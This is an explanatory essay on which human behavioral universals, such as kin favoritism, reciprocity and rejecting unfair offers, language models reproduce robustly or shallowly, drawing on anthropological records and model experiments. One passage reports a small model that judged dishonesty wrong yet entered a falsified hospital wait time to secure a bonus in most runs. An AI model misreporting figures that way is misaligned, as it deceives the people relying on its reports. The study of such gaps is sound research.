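# Which human behavioral universals language models reproduce robustly and which only shallowly

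## Human universals and what it means for a language model to reproduce one

Human universals are features of behavior, mind and society found in every people anthropologists have described, including returning favors and a special attachment to relatives. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may have acquired some of these dispositions along with the language. Or they may have acquired only the familiar descriptions of them, which would be enough to pass a familiar test. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists now run many of their human experiments on models, and the results depend a good deal on how they pose the question.

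A language model will often say that people who witness their brother committing a burglary would not report him, because loyalty to family holds them back. The same model says it would report him if it were the witness. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found this split in six models. Across strangers, friends and relatives, the models predicted that people would report about half the time, but chose reporting for themselves more than 90% of the time.

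Neither the prediction nor the model's own choice clearly shows the human disposition. The prediction correctly describes people as going easier on their own family, but it is possible to predict a pattern without sharing it. A criminologist can predict that most people will shield a brother and still turn in her own. The model's own choice seems like better evidence, but the model has no brother and made no call to the police, so it is unclear what its "yes" amounts to. Before anyone can say that a model reproduces a human universal, they have to settle what the universal is and which kind of answer counts.

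### What counts as a universal

The usual definition of human universals comes from the anthropologist Donald Brown, whose *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004) defines them as features of mind, behavior, language, society or culture "found among all peoples known to ethnography and history". The qualifier "known to ethnography and history" matters because nobody has examined every society and most claims of universality rest on loose samples of ethnographic reports.

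Brown sorts universals by how strictly they hold. An absolute universal has no known exceptions; his examples include gossip, the family, play, cooperation and reciprocity. A near universal has a few. Almost every people keeps dogs and makes fire, but there are good reports of a handful that had no dogs, or that used fire without knowing how to start one. A conditional universal holds only when some condition is met. For example, not every culture favors one hand for greetings and oaths, but those that do favor the right. A statistical universal appears in unrelated societies much more often than chance would produce. In a surprising number of unrelated languages, the word for the pupil of the eye refers to a little person, apparently because people everywhere see their own small reflection in other people's eyes.

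Conditional universals are the most instructive for work on models, because the rule is universal even though the behavior is not. Brown compares them to calluses, which many people don't have but which sustained friction will produce on the hand.

By the same reasoning, we can separate surface universals, which an observer can see or an informant can describe, from universals of the underlying mental mechanism. Smiling is a surface universal. Brown's tentative example of a universal mechanism is that people seem to average the faces around them and use the result as a baseline for judging attractiveness. Because faces differ between populations, this shared mechanism produces different standards of beauty, which a visitor would probably record as a cultural difference.

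With language models, the worry is mostly the opposite, that similar behavior may come from different mechanisms. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of whether models respond to realized and unrealized outcomes as people do, warns that a model can reproduce a human pattern through a process that doesn't resemble the human one. A model's answers to prompts are therefore weak evidence about its mechanisms, even when the answers look human.

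Brown also borrows a distinction from linguistics between "emic" features, which a people's own culture recognizes and names, and "etic" features, which exist whether or not anyone has noticed them. For example, every people has grammar, though some have no concept of it. He thinks emic universals are probably much rarer. Written text contains plenty of explicit commentary on family loyalty and fair dealing, and it also records conduct that the writer never comments on. A model could learn to repeat the commentary well while still reproducing the conduct poorly.

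### How a model could come to have one, or not

A language model is a large neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters until it predicts the text of books, articles and websites well. Researchers call the result a base model (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller set of examples and on people's ratings of its answers. Users and experimenters interact with the finished model through a prompt, the text it receives as input. A prompt doesn't change the network's parameters, but it can change the model's behavior a great deal, for example by assigning it a role or telling it to reason step by step. Models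 also usually sample from their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Pretraining can lead fairly directly to human-like behavior, because predicting how a story continues requires some model of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which David's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model many such characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant inherits much of human psychology. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which probably nobody deliberately trained it to do. Marks and colleagues acknowledge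 that how much of an assistant's behavior this account explains is an open question.

Post-training partly counteracts this. Developers reward helpful, accurate and harmless answers, which selects for what a considerate person ought to do more than for what people usually do. The burglary case is consistent with this, since the models' own choices were close to their judgments of what is right and far from their predictions of what people would do. Either outcome, human-like or not, is therefore plausible before testing, and a model may well be human-like in one disposition and not in another.

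### Four ways a disposition can show

A disposition is a stable tendency to act or judge in a certain way across situations that share a relevant feature. A model's disposition can appear in four places, each with its own human comparison.

| Way | In the burglary case | Human data to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Do people report a brother? | How often people report |
| Judged | Is it right to report a brother? | What people call right |
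| Advised | A user saw her brother break into a house. What should she do? | What people advise |
| Enacted | The model is the witness and picks an option itself | What people do when they are the witness |

Researchers do not always distinguish a model's predictions of human behavior from its own behavior, and the results differ when they do. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tasks to test whether a model can predict a person's move in a game and how it chooses a move on its own behalf. In prediction, general-purpose models came closer to the population mean than models trained specifically on behavioral data, but they tended to underestimate how much people differ from one another, an error that an average hides.

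Judgment and choice agreed in the burglary case, but they can differ. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave models the same scenarios in separate calls, once in the third person and once with the model as the actor. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on a figure below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the honest number, but when placed in Dana's role, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across all the scenarios that passed screening, it about one time in five took the action it had judged to be wrong.

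Some of that gap may come from the format. The model reasoned before judging but had to choose its action with a single letter, and the gap narrowed when it reasoned about the stakes before acting. Post-training also matters, since Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the gap, while Tulu 3, which was post-trained differently from the same pretrained weights, showed no gap that the test could detect.

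Economists have long made a similar distinction between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their choices imply). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies it to models by comparing the general principles they state with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. The distinction is useful but too coarse here, because it has no separate category for predictions about other people, which the burglary case depends on.

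"Enacted" is the hardest of the four to define, because a model has no relatives, doesn't get hungry and has no use for money. A person who shields a brother is protecting an actual relative, and a person who turns down an insulting offer gives up money that could have bought dinner. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) set the stakes of their experiments at a full day's local wage so that turning down an offer would mean a real loss.

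The outcomes a model consistently prefers are the obvious candidates for another kind of payoff, but Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that they did not work as incentives. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and fitted rankings that predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the piece won. Blind judges (also language models) preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a direct exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could do better work on the same tasks.

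For a language model, the size of a payoff in a game may be part of the wording rather than a real stake. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing only the units of the payoffs, with no consequence for anyone, shifted one model's cooperation rate by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that five models often shifted in opposite directions. Raising real stakes usually has modest effects on people.

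"Enacted" therefore has to refer only to the option a model picks when the set-up makes it the actor and states the consequences of each option. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues attribute any psychological trait to a model, they mean a systematic pattern in its responses and make no claim about an underlying state.

### The rules of the games

Many tests of enacted dispositions use a few games from experimental economics. Most of the payoffs below come from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026).

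In the ultimatum game, two players have 100 points to share. The proposer offers some of them to the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about points would accept any positive offer. Rejecting one is a form of costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who broke a norm.

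In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other has no veto, so a purely selfish divider gives nothing.

In the trust game, an investor chooses how much of an endowment to send to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies that amount (usually by three), and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor has 10 points and sends them all, the trustee receives 30. The investor then ends with 15 points if the trustee returns half, and with zero if the trustee returns nothing.

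The public-goods game gives each of four players 20 points per round, and each decides how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each of the four, a rate that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses as well, so a player who contributes $c_i$ earns

$$20 - c_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j.$$

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Some versions add a punishment stage, in which a player can spend one point to remove three from someone else.

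In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the game is repeated, as in Bin Tareaf's ten-round version, players can base their choices on how the other has treated them, which is direct reciprocity.

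A human anchor is the published human value against which researchers compare a model. Bin Tareaf's anchors for the one-shot games are averages over many studies. On average, people offer 40% of the sum in the ultimatum game and reject 16% of offers, give 28% in the dictator game, and in the trust game send half the endowment and return 37% of the available amount.

### Robust and shallow reproduction

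A directional effect is the way behavior shifts when one feature of a situation changes. For example, people help siblings more than cousins, and they reject an offer of 10% of the money more often than an offer of 40%. A language model reproduces a human directional effect robustly if the effect keeps its direction and most of its size when experimenters change the test's wording, layout, cover story, language and payoffs. The reproduction is shallow if the effect appears in familiar prompts but shrinks, disappears or reverses in unfamiliar ones.

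The direction of an effect is a better target for a model than its absolute level, because the level often varies between human populations. Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 populations on five continents, and in all of them rejections became less common as offers rose from nothing to an even split. But the share of people willing to reject a 10% offer was under 15% in five populations and over 60% in four others. A model that rejected a tenth of such offers would resemble the Tsimane of Bolivia or the Samburu of Kenya, and one that rejected two thirds would resemble some of the other populations. A model whose rejections became more common as offers rose toward an even split would match none of the 15.

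Matching only the direction of an effect is a weak test, though, because random guessing would get it right half the time. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), large replication efforts found that GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of published main effects but only 46–63% of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and that its effects were often larger than the human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which reviews ways of validating simulated participants, classes agreement in direction and significance as a coarse check. This is why the definition of robust reproduction also requires most of the effect's size.

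Contamination, the presence of an experiment and its results in a model's training text, is a more serious problem because it lets the model recall the published finding. The ultimatum game has been a textbook example for decades, so a model that rejects low offers in the standard wording may only be repeating a well-known result.

Experimenters respond with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a test made to see whether the result holds. Bin Tareaf separates representation-level changes, which present the same information differently (for example, by listing the two actions in the opposite order), from design-level changes, which alter what the model is told (for example, by describing the options in moral terms). An altered-payoff test changes the rules so that the published result is no longer the profitable one. In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, the responder gets 40 points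 for rejecting an offer. Rejections should still fall as offers rise, as they do with humans, but the cutoff should now be 40. A model that still accepts 30 is probably following published results rather than the rules in the prompt.

A behavior that survives perturbation must also match what people do to count as reproducing a human universal. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. People typically settle for less than the gamble's average value of 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 did too, at 7.57, but GPT-5.6 was indifferent at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality. Rewording the prompt hardly moved the newer models. The researchers' explanation for these results is that newer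 models more often calculate the expected value. Of the four current models tested on the full set of rewordings, Claude Opus 5 was the most risk-averse, and so perhaps the most human-looking, but it was also the one whose answer shifted with the phrasing, by close to a full token.

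## What the cross-cultural record supports

To test whether a language model reproduces a human universal, we need to know what people do and in how many places. Anthropologists have lists of proposed universals, archives of fieldwork and a smaller number of experiments. These sources differ a lot in quality, and most record what people approve of, which isn't always what they do.

### Brown's list

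Donald Brown came to study universals by losing a bet with his colleague Donald Symons, who claimed that some sex differences in sexual behavior hold everywhere. Brown had taken the typical relativist side, as he recounts in *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, a later essay on his book of that name. Relativism was the default in American anthropology for much of the twentieth century, and some of the field's most famous work consisted of counterexamples to supposed universals. In the early 1980s, other researchers refuted several of these counterexamples. Ekkehart Malotki showed that the Hopi have a sense of time, which Benjamin Lee Whorf had denied, and Deborah Gewertz showed that women did not dominate among the Tchambuli of New Guinea, contrary to Margaret Mead's report.

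Brown gathered the surviving claims into a chapter written as the ethnography of an imaginary society, the "Universal People". Most people outside anthropology know the list from *The Blank Slate*, where the psychologist Steven Pinker reprinted a slightly modified version. That version, Brown's *Human Universals* (2002), lists short phrases alphabetically. Those relevant here include "reciprocal exchanges", negative reciprocity (revenge), a concept of fairness, in-group bias, redress of wrongs, disapproval of stinginess and a preference for one's own children and close kin.

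According to its headnote, *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals* (1991) consists mainly of surface traits that ethnographers noticed. It omits near universals, conditional universals and the deeper features of the mind that only experiments reveal. Brown has also named entries he would revisit, including the Oedipus complex, and other researchers have since revised the claims about color words.

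The more basic complaint is that the list contains no evidence. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, note that Brown's book gives no data for its claims about universal moral notions and recommend treating them as hypotheses. Some well-accepted universals have fared poorly when researchers sampled more widely. The "Big Five" personality dimensions, for example, hold up in wealthy industrial countries, but among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian lowlands, personality varies along two dimensions (Singh 2025, *Cultural Universals*).

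Most entries on the list of universals, even if true, do not predict behavior. A people can have the concept of fairness and still divide a windfall nine to one, so that entry rules out almost nothing a person or a model might do in a game. A testable version must specify the direction of an effect on a particular choice. "Preference for own children and close kin" comes closest because it already contains a comparison. It becomes a prediction once we add that what the helper gives up and what the recipient gains stay the same while the relationship changes.

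Entries can also conflict. The list includes both revenge and mediation of conflict, so an injured person might do either and the response would count as universal. Another entry is "discrepancies between speech, thought, and action", which is a reason for caution about measuring the other entries by asking people questions.

Finally, a shared disposition can look different from place to place, as standards of beauty do. Singh points to jealousy, which varies considerably in severity between societies. Part of that variation seems to follow differences in how much fathers invest in their children and how sure they are of paternity. A test for one fixed level of jealousy would miss this pattern. In a more extreme case, the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost lullabies after their population shrank several times, though the psychological capacity to sing and respond to them appears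 to be universal.

### Sixty societies, coded by hand

Curry and colleagues tried to supply the missing data for moral rules. Drawing on game theory, they propose that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems that people everywhere face, in which cooperation leaves everyone better off. They predict that people will consider seven behaviors good wherever these problems arise: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession.

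The researchers took their material from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies in which professional indexers have labeled each paragraph by subject. They used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and was home for more than a year to at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language. The researchers collected every paragraph indexed under ethics or norms and added others found by keyword search, for a total of 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

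Two of the authors read each paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Agreement was moderate overall (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), good for property (0.75) and poor for fairness (0.14). Agreement on fairness was poor because the third coder had counted praise of sharing in general, whereas the authors wanted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything.

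Curry and colleagues ended up with 962 judgments, and 961 were favorable. The exception comes from the Chuuk, an island people of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admire a person who steals openly, because it shows dominance and a lack of fear. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property as good, so the evidence is favorable overall even there. Curry and colleagues interpret the exception as a case where another valued trait, the display of toughness, outweighed respect for property.

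That reading is plausible for the Chuuk, but nearly any counterexample could be explained the same way. According to the theory, people condemn a cooperative act only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what would falsify the theory. He mentions utilitarians who see nothing special in kinship and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for such views in the 60 societies and found none, so these people are probably outliers.

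The coding rules also make the 99.9% figure look somewhat stronger than it is. Coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. But the word "loyalty" already partly praises the behavior, so an ethnographer's use of it may not reflect what the locals think. Still, the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph was favorable or unfavorable, only about whether it had moral content at all, so it seems unlikely that they missed many condemnations.

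The frequency of each behavior is more informative than the near-unanimous approval. Property appeared in 90% of the societies and helping kin in 78%, but fairness appeared in only 15% (nine societies). The median society had five of the seven behaviors, and the frequencies did not differ significantly between regions.

A low count here is weak evidence that a moral is absent, because the ethnographers were not surveying morality and wrote about it when it came up. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven morals (a correlation of 0.43), as we would expect if gaps in coverage explain many of the missing cases. The narrow definition of fairness must also have lowered its count. What ethnographers chose to record could bias the archive too, since Brown complains that his colleagues paid far more attention to differences between societies than to what they share.

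### What relativists still get right

For these seven behaviors, the evidence supports Curry and colleagues' conclusion that the philosopher John Locke was wrong when he wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is slighted or condemned in some society. More recently, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that nobody had yet identified any substantive universal moral rules. But if it were ordinary for a culture to condemn family loyalty, there should have been at least one clear case among 60 varied societies.

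The evidence is consistent with a more modest relativism, in which societies share moral values but rank them differently. That was the coders' impression, but they recorded only whether a moral was present, so they could not measure how strongly people held it or what people did when two morals conflicted. Family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others, and a duty of revenge that was overwhelming in one society gave way to group harmony in another. The coders also found 18 passages in which two of the morals conflicted, half of them between helping family and helping the group.

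The philosopher David Wong's comment on the article includes an example very close to the burglary case. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness over his father when they conflict. If two Confucians can disagree about this, there is probably no universal answer to whether a witness should report a brother, though people everywhere probably think the relationship matters. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021) reach a similar position in their review, *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*. They propose several moralities with evolutionary roots, which societies promote to very different degrees depending on their history, religion, kinship structure and markets.

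Two neighboring peoples may share a rule because one copied it from the other, or because both inherited it from the same ancestors, so counting them as two confirmations would exaggerate the evidence. Anthropologists call this old objection Galton's problem. The 60-society sample was designed to reduce the problem by spreading the cases out, but Curry and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't solve it, and Singh makes the same point about all the standard samples. The problem weakens claims about why a trait is universal more than claims that it is widespread. Dogs, for example, are nearly everywhere because people passed them on.

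### The machine-read extension to 256 societies

Reading paragraphs by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) built a dictionary for *Moral universals* to detect moral content by counting words. They and five colleagues wrote down words and phrases that signal each of the seven morals or its violation, such as "kept her promise" for reciprocity and "deadbeat dad" for a failure of family duty. They expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words, and removed irrelevant additions. Software then calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that belonged to each list.

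The analysis covered all 9,653 paragraphs that the archive indexes under ethics, which describe 256 societies, including the original 60. A statistical model, fitted to the earlier hand coding and then applied to the full set, converted word percentages into a yes or no for each moral.

| Behavior | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 78% |
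| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (word count adds generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Across all 256 societies, the predicted figures are 80% for kin, 90% for group, 74% for reciprocity, 81% for bravery, 84% for deference, 47% for fairness and 78% for property.

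These percentages are mostly too high. In the 60 societies where a comparison is possible, the word count gave higher figures than the human coders did for every moral except property. The model classified about 80% of paragraphs correctly, but only because most paragraphs contain no moral of a given kind. For family, it flagged 110 of the 138 paragraphs that the human coders had marked but also wrongly flagged 469 others, so fewer than one in five of the paragraphs it flagged were correct. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error should be about the same in both groups of societies, since their paragraphs contain similar shares of moral words. If so, the true prevalence in the 196 new societies is close to that in the original 60. This inference is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence than human coding of the 196 new societies would be.

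A word count also can't separate approval from disapproval. A call to abandon one's family would score as high on family as praise for families. Alfano and colleagues give the example of the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus says he has come to set a man against his father.

The paragraphs that the researchers went back and read may be the most useful part of the study for anyone designing tests. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers, which limits any universal about bravery in combat. According to one report on the Navajo, every favor creates a debt, but according to another, help is free and nobody has a moral duty to return it. The paragraphs repeatedly describe admired theft. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and on the island of Wogeo, off New Guinea, relatives of young men who raided another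 village's gardens treated the raids as a good joke.

The victims in several of these thefts are outsiders. Brown's list includes the limited range of moral sentiments, and the codebook for the 60 societies defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A fair test of the property rule should therefore specify whose property it is.

### Approving of a rule and obeying it

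Both archive studies concern what people call good. A villager can sincerely praise fairness and still cheat, and other villagers usually know this. In one Greek village that Alfano and colleagues cite, people assumed that nobody, not even a brother, would be impartial where his own interests were involved, so they divided things by drawing lots. This practice is good evidence both that they valued fair division and that they didn't expect it from each other.

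Psychologists have the same difficulty with individuals. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* examines the gap between the ideals people endorse across situations and what they do in a particular one. In the terms used for models, researchers can learn about judged dispositions from the archives, and a little about advised ones. To study enacted dispositions, they need to watch people make choices in which they must give something up.

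Older counts of customs have the same limitation, but they show how much a rule can vary. Curry and colleagues collect several of these counts. Ethnographers report that 48 of the 80 societies with data prescribe revenge. Vengeance by a kin group is legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38. So revenge may be known everywhere, as Brown's list indicates, but many societies do not require it.

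### Economic games in small-scale societies

The best cross-cultural evidence on fairness in practice comes from Joseph Henrich and many other anthropologists and economists, who ran the ultimatum game with small-scale foragers, herders and farmers. Their first round of fieldwork covered 15 societies, where the mean offer ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Responders in several societies rejected no offers, while the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected about 40%.

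People did not behave like purely selfish players in any society, but societies differed widely on the right amount to offer. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. An individual's age, sex or wealth explained much less of the variation. Some of it seems to come from local customs that players recognized in the game. Among the Gnau and their neighbors the Au, responders turned down even offers above half, probably because accepting a large gift there obligates the recipient.

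In the later study, on costly punishment, responders said in advance which offers they would reject. This gave a rejection rate for every possible offer, including those nobody made. Rejections fell steadily as offers rose to an even split, but above that some populations rejected more again. The effect to look for in a model is therefore a fall in rejections as offers rise from nothing to half.

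Henrich and colleagues also ran a game in which the punisher had not been wronged. One player divides a sum with another, as in the dictator game, and a third player, given a separate amount half as large, can pay to punish the divider. If the sum is $100 and the divider keeps $90, the third player can give up $10 of her $50 to take $30 from the divider, leaving the divider with $60 and the recipient still with $10. People in all 15 populations were more willing to punish more unequal divisions, but their overall willingness to punish varied widely between populations. Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game.

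How much people cooperate also varies between larger societies. *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* found more cooperation in societies where people perceived stronger norms of honor, although the effect was small.

Even within one society, people who agree that a division should be fair can disagree about what fair means. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, commenting on Curry and colleagues, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a shared sum. The player who had worked more thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other preferred an equal split. How a person's own position affects their idea of fairness may be easier to test than fairness itself.

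### Kin favoritism and Hamilton's rule

Kin favoritism is unusual among these dispositions because biologists have a formula for it. An animal that helps another at its own expense should leave fewer descendants, so natural selection would seem to weed out the tendency to help. The biologist William Hamilton saw that relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that causes its bearer to help a relative can spread through the relative's offspring. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, gives Hamilton's rule for when selection favors the helping behavior:

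$$rB - C > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad rB > C.$$

Here $C$ is the cost to the helper and $B$ the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive success, and $r$ is the relatedness between the two. Roughly, $r$ measures how far the recipient's genes deviate from the population average in the same direction as the helper's. It is ½ for full siblings, ⅛ for first cousins and 0 for a random member of the population.

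Suppose that helping costs one unit, and compare a benefit of 3 units with a benefit of 10.

| Recipient | $r$ | $rB - C$ with $B = 3$ | $rB - C$ with $B = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 0.5 | 0.5 (help) | 4 (help) |
| Cousin | 0.125 | −0.625 (don't) | 0.25 (help) |
| Stranger | 0 | −1 (don't) | −1 (don't) |

The benefit to a sibling has to exceed twice the cost to the helper, and the benefit to a cousin eight times the cost. No benefit to a stranger is large enough if the helper gets nothing in return. People do help strangers, but the usual explanations (repayment, reputation, punishment of those who refuse) involve returns to the helper, which this calculation leaves out.

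Hamilton's rule describes what selection favors over generations, and nobody needs to calculate it. Frank notes that Hamilton used it to form qualitative hypotheses and interpret results, and did the exact calculations with other models, so it would be odd to expect people to follow it exactly. Their kinship terms don't track relatedness exactly, and most people would help a spouse before a cousin, even though a spouse is usually no closer genetically than a stranger. We can expect an ordering, with more help for closer relatives, and help at greater cost when the benefit is larger.

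*An Experimental Study of Kin and Ethnic Favoritism* tested part of this with money in three countries. In a game resembling bribery, one player could offer a second player a payment. If the second player accepted, they could then pay to benefit the first at a third person's expense. The researchers recruited relatives, members of the same ethnic group and strangers, and varied who played with whom. They found kin favoritism in all three countries, while favoritism toward co-ethnics and friends varied. Favoritism was more common where people marry within the group and kin networks are dense.

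This is good evidence that people favor relatives over strangers, and the favoritism came at someone else's expense, so it was more than ordinary generosity. But it doesn't test the formula. Money is only a stand-in for reproduction, and comparing kin with co-ethnics and strangers doesn't show whether people value a sibling's gain four times as much as a cousin's, as the values of $r$ imply.

In a hypothetical case that Smith and Kurzban cite, people say they are more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. This fits Hamilton's rule, which counts the deaths and rescues of siblings but not those of strangers. But the same people judge the two killings equally impermissible, so a model that showed kin favoritism in its choices but not in its moral judgments would not necessarily depart from the human pattern.

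### Effects to test in a model

The following table lists predictions based on this evidence. The percentages measure approval in the 60 hand-coded societies, so they are minimum estimates of how widespread a value is and provide little evidence about conduct.

| Disposition | Directional effect to expect | Support | Where cultures differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin favoritism | At equal cost and benefit, more help for a sibling than a cousin, and for a cousin than a stranger | Strong for kin over strangers (78%; favoritism in all three countries tested); weaker for degrees of kinship | Who counts as kin; whether family comes before group or law |
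| In-group favoritism | More help for a member of one's own group than for an outsider | Moderate (73%), with mixed results in the three-country experiment | Which groups count, and how much |
| Direct reciprocity | More help for someone who helped than for someone who refused | Moderate (72%, a figure that includes revenge) | Whether a favor creates a debt |
| Revenge | More willingness to harm someone who did harm first | Moderate; 48 of 80 societies prescribe it | Whether it is a duty, an option or a threat to group harmony |
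| Indirect reciprocity | More help for someone known to have been generous to others | Weak; individual ethnographies and Brown's list, with no separate count | What earns a good name, such as healing or fighting |
| Rejecting unfair offers | Fewer rejections as offers rise from nothing to half | Strong; all 15 populations, with real money | The level at every offer; rejection of offers above half |
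| Third-party punishment | More paid punishment as a division becomes more unequal | Strong; all 15 populations, with real money | The level |
| Fair division | People who contributed more favor proportional shares, and people who contributed less favor equal ones | Weak; one experiment, and 15% under a narrow definition | Which rule of division is customary |
| Respect for possession | Taking from one's own group seems worse than taking from an enemy or outsider | Strong for the basic rule (90%); the group effect rests on scattered reports | Who may own what; whether daring theft earns admiration |
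| Deference | More deference to an elder or chief than to an equal | Moderate (58%) | How much rank matters |
| Bravery | More praise for facing danger than for avoiding it | Moderate (53%) | Whether fighting counts; the !Kung are an exception |

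## Surveys: what models say people value

Much of the evidence for human universals concerns what people approve of, so a questionnaire is an obvious way to look for the same values in a language model. Large international surveys have already collected the human answers, and asking a model the same questions takes little effort.

### What a questionnaire can measure

Depending on its wording, a questionnaire records either a predicted disposition (what the model predicts about other people) or a judged one (the answer it gives for itself). The model's behavior can differ from its answers, as when OLMo entered a false waiting time. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that tests of sexism, racism and morality gave moderately stable scores when the items and prompts changed, but a stable score can still predict behavior poorly.

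The results also depend on which of the two kinds of question researchers ask. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and moral beliefs. For Jordan, for example, they asked a question in Arabic with nothing added, put the sentence "I am from Jordan" before it, asked the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked how someone from Jordan would answer. They measured the distance between the model's answers and the country's real answers, where 0 means identical, and calculated how much each version reduced that distance compared with the plain English question.

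GPT-5.4 started about 0.34 away from the human answers. Asking in the local language moved it 0.005 farther away. Stating the user's country brought it 0.007 closer, role-play brought it 0.031 closer, and prediction brought it 0.073 closer. The order was the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. Prediction removed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's gap. Some gap is unavoidable because the model had to pick a single answer, while people in one country give several. GPT-5.4 did better at prediction than at role-play in all 13 combinations of country and language, so results from the two methods are not interchangeable.

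### Moral stereotypes of 48 countries

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, tested models' predictions about people's moral values. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. Participants rated statements from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire covering six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked models to estimate how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers from OpenAI's models alone.

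To measure the overall error for a country, they used the Euclidean distance between the model's estimates $m_k$ and the real averages $h_k$ for the six values:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k - h_k)^2}.$$

A model that is half a point off on every value has a distance of $\sqrt{6 \times 0.25}$, or about 1.22, whether its scores are too high or too low. The direction of the errors therefore has to be checked separately.

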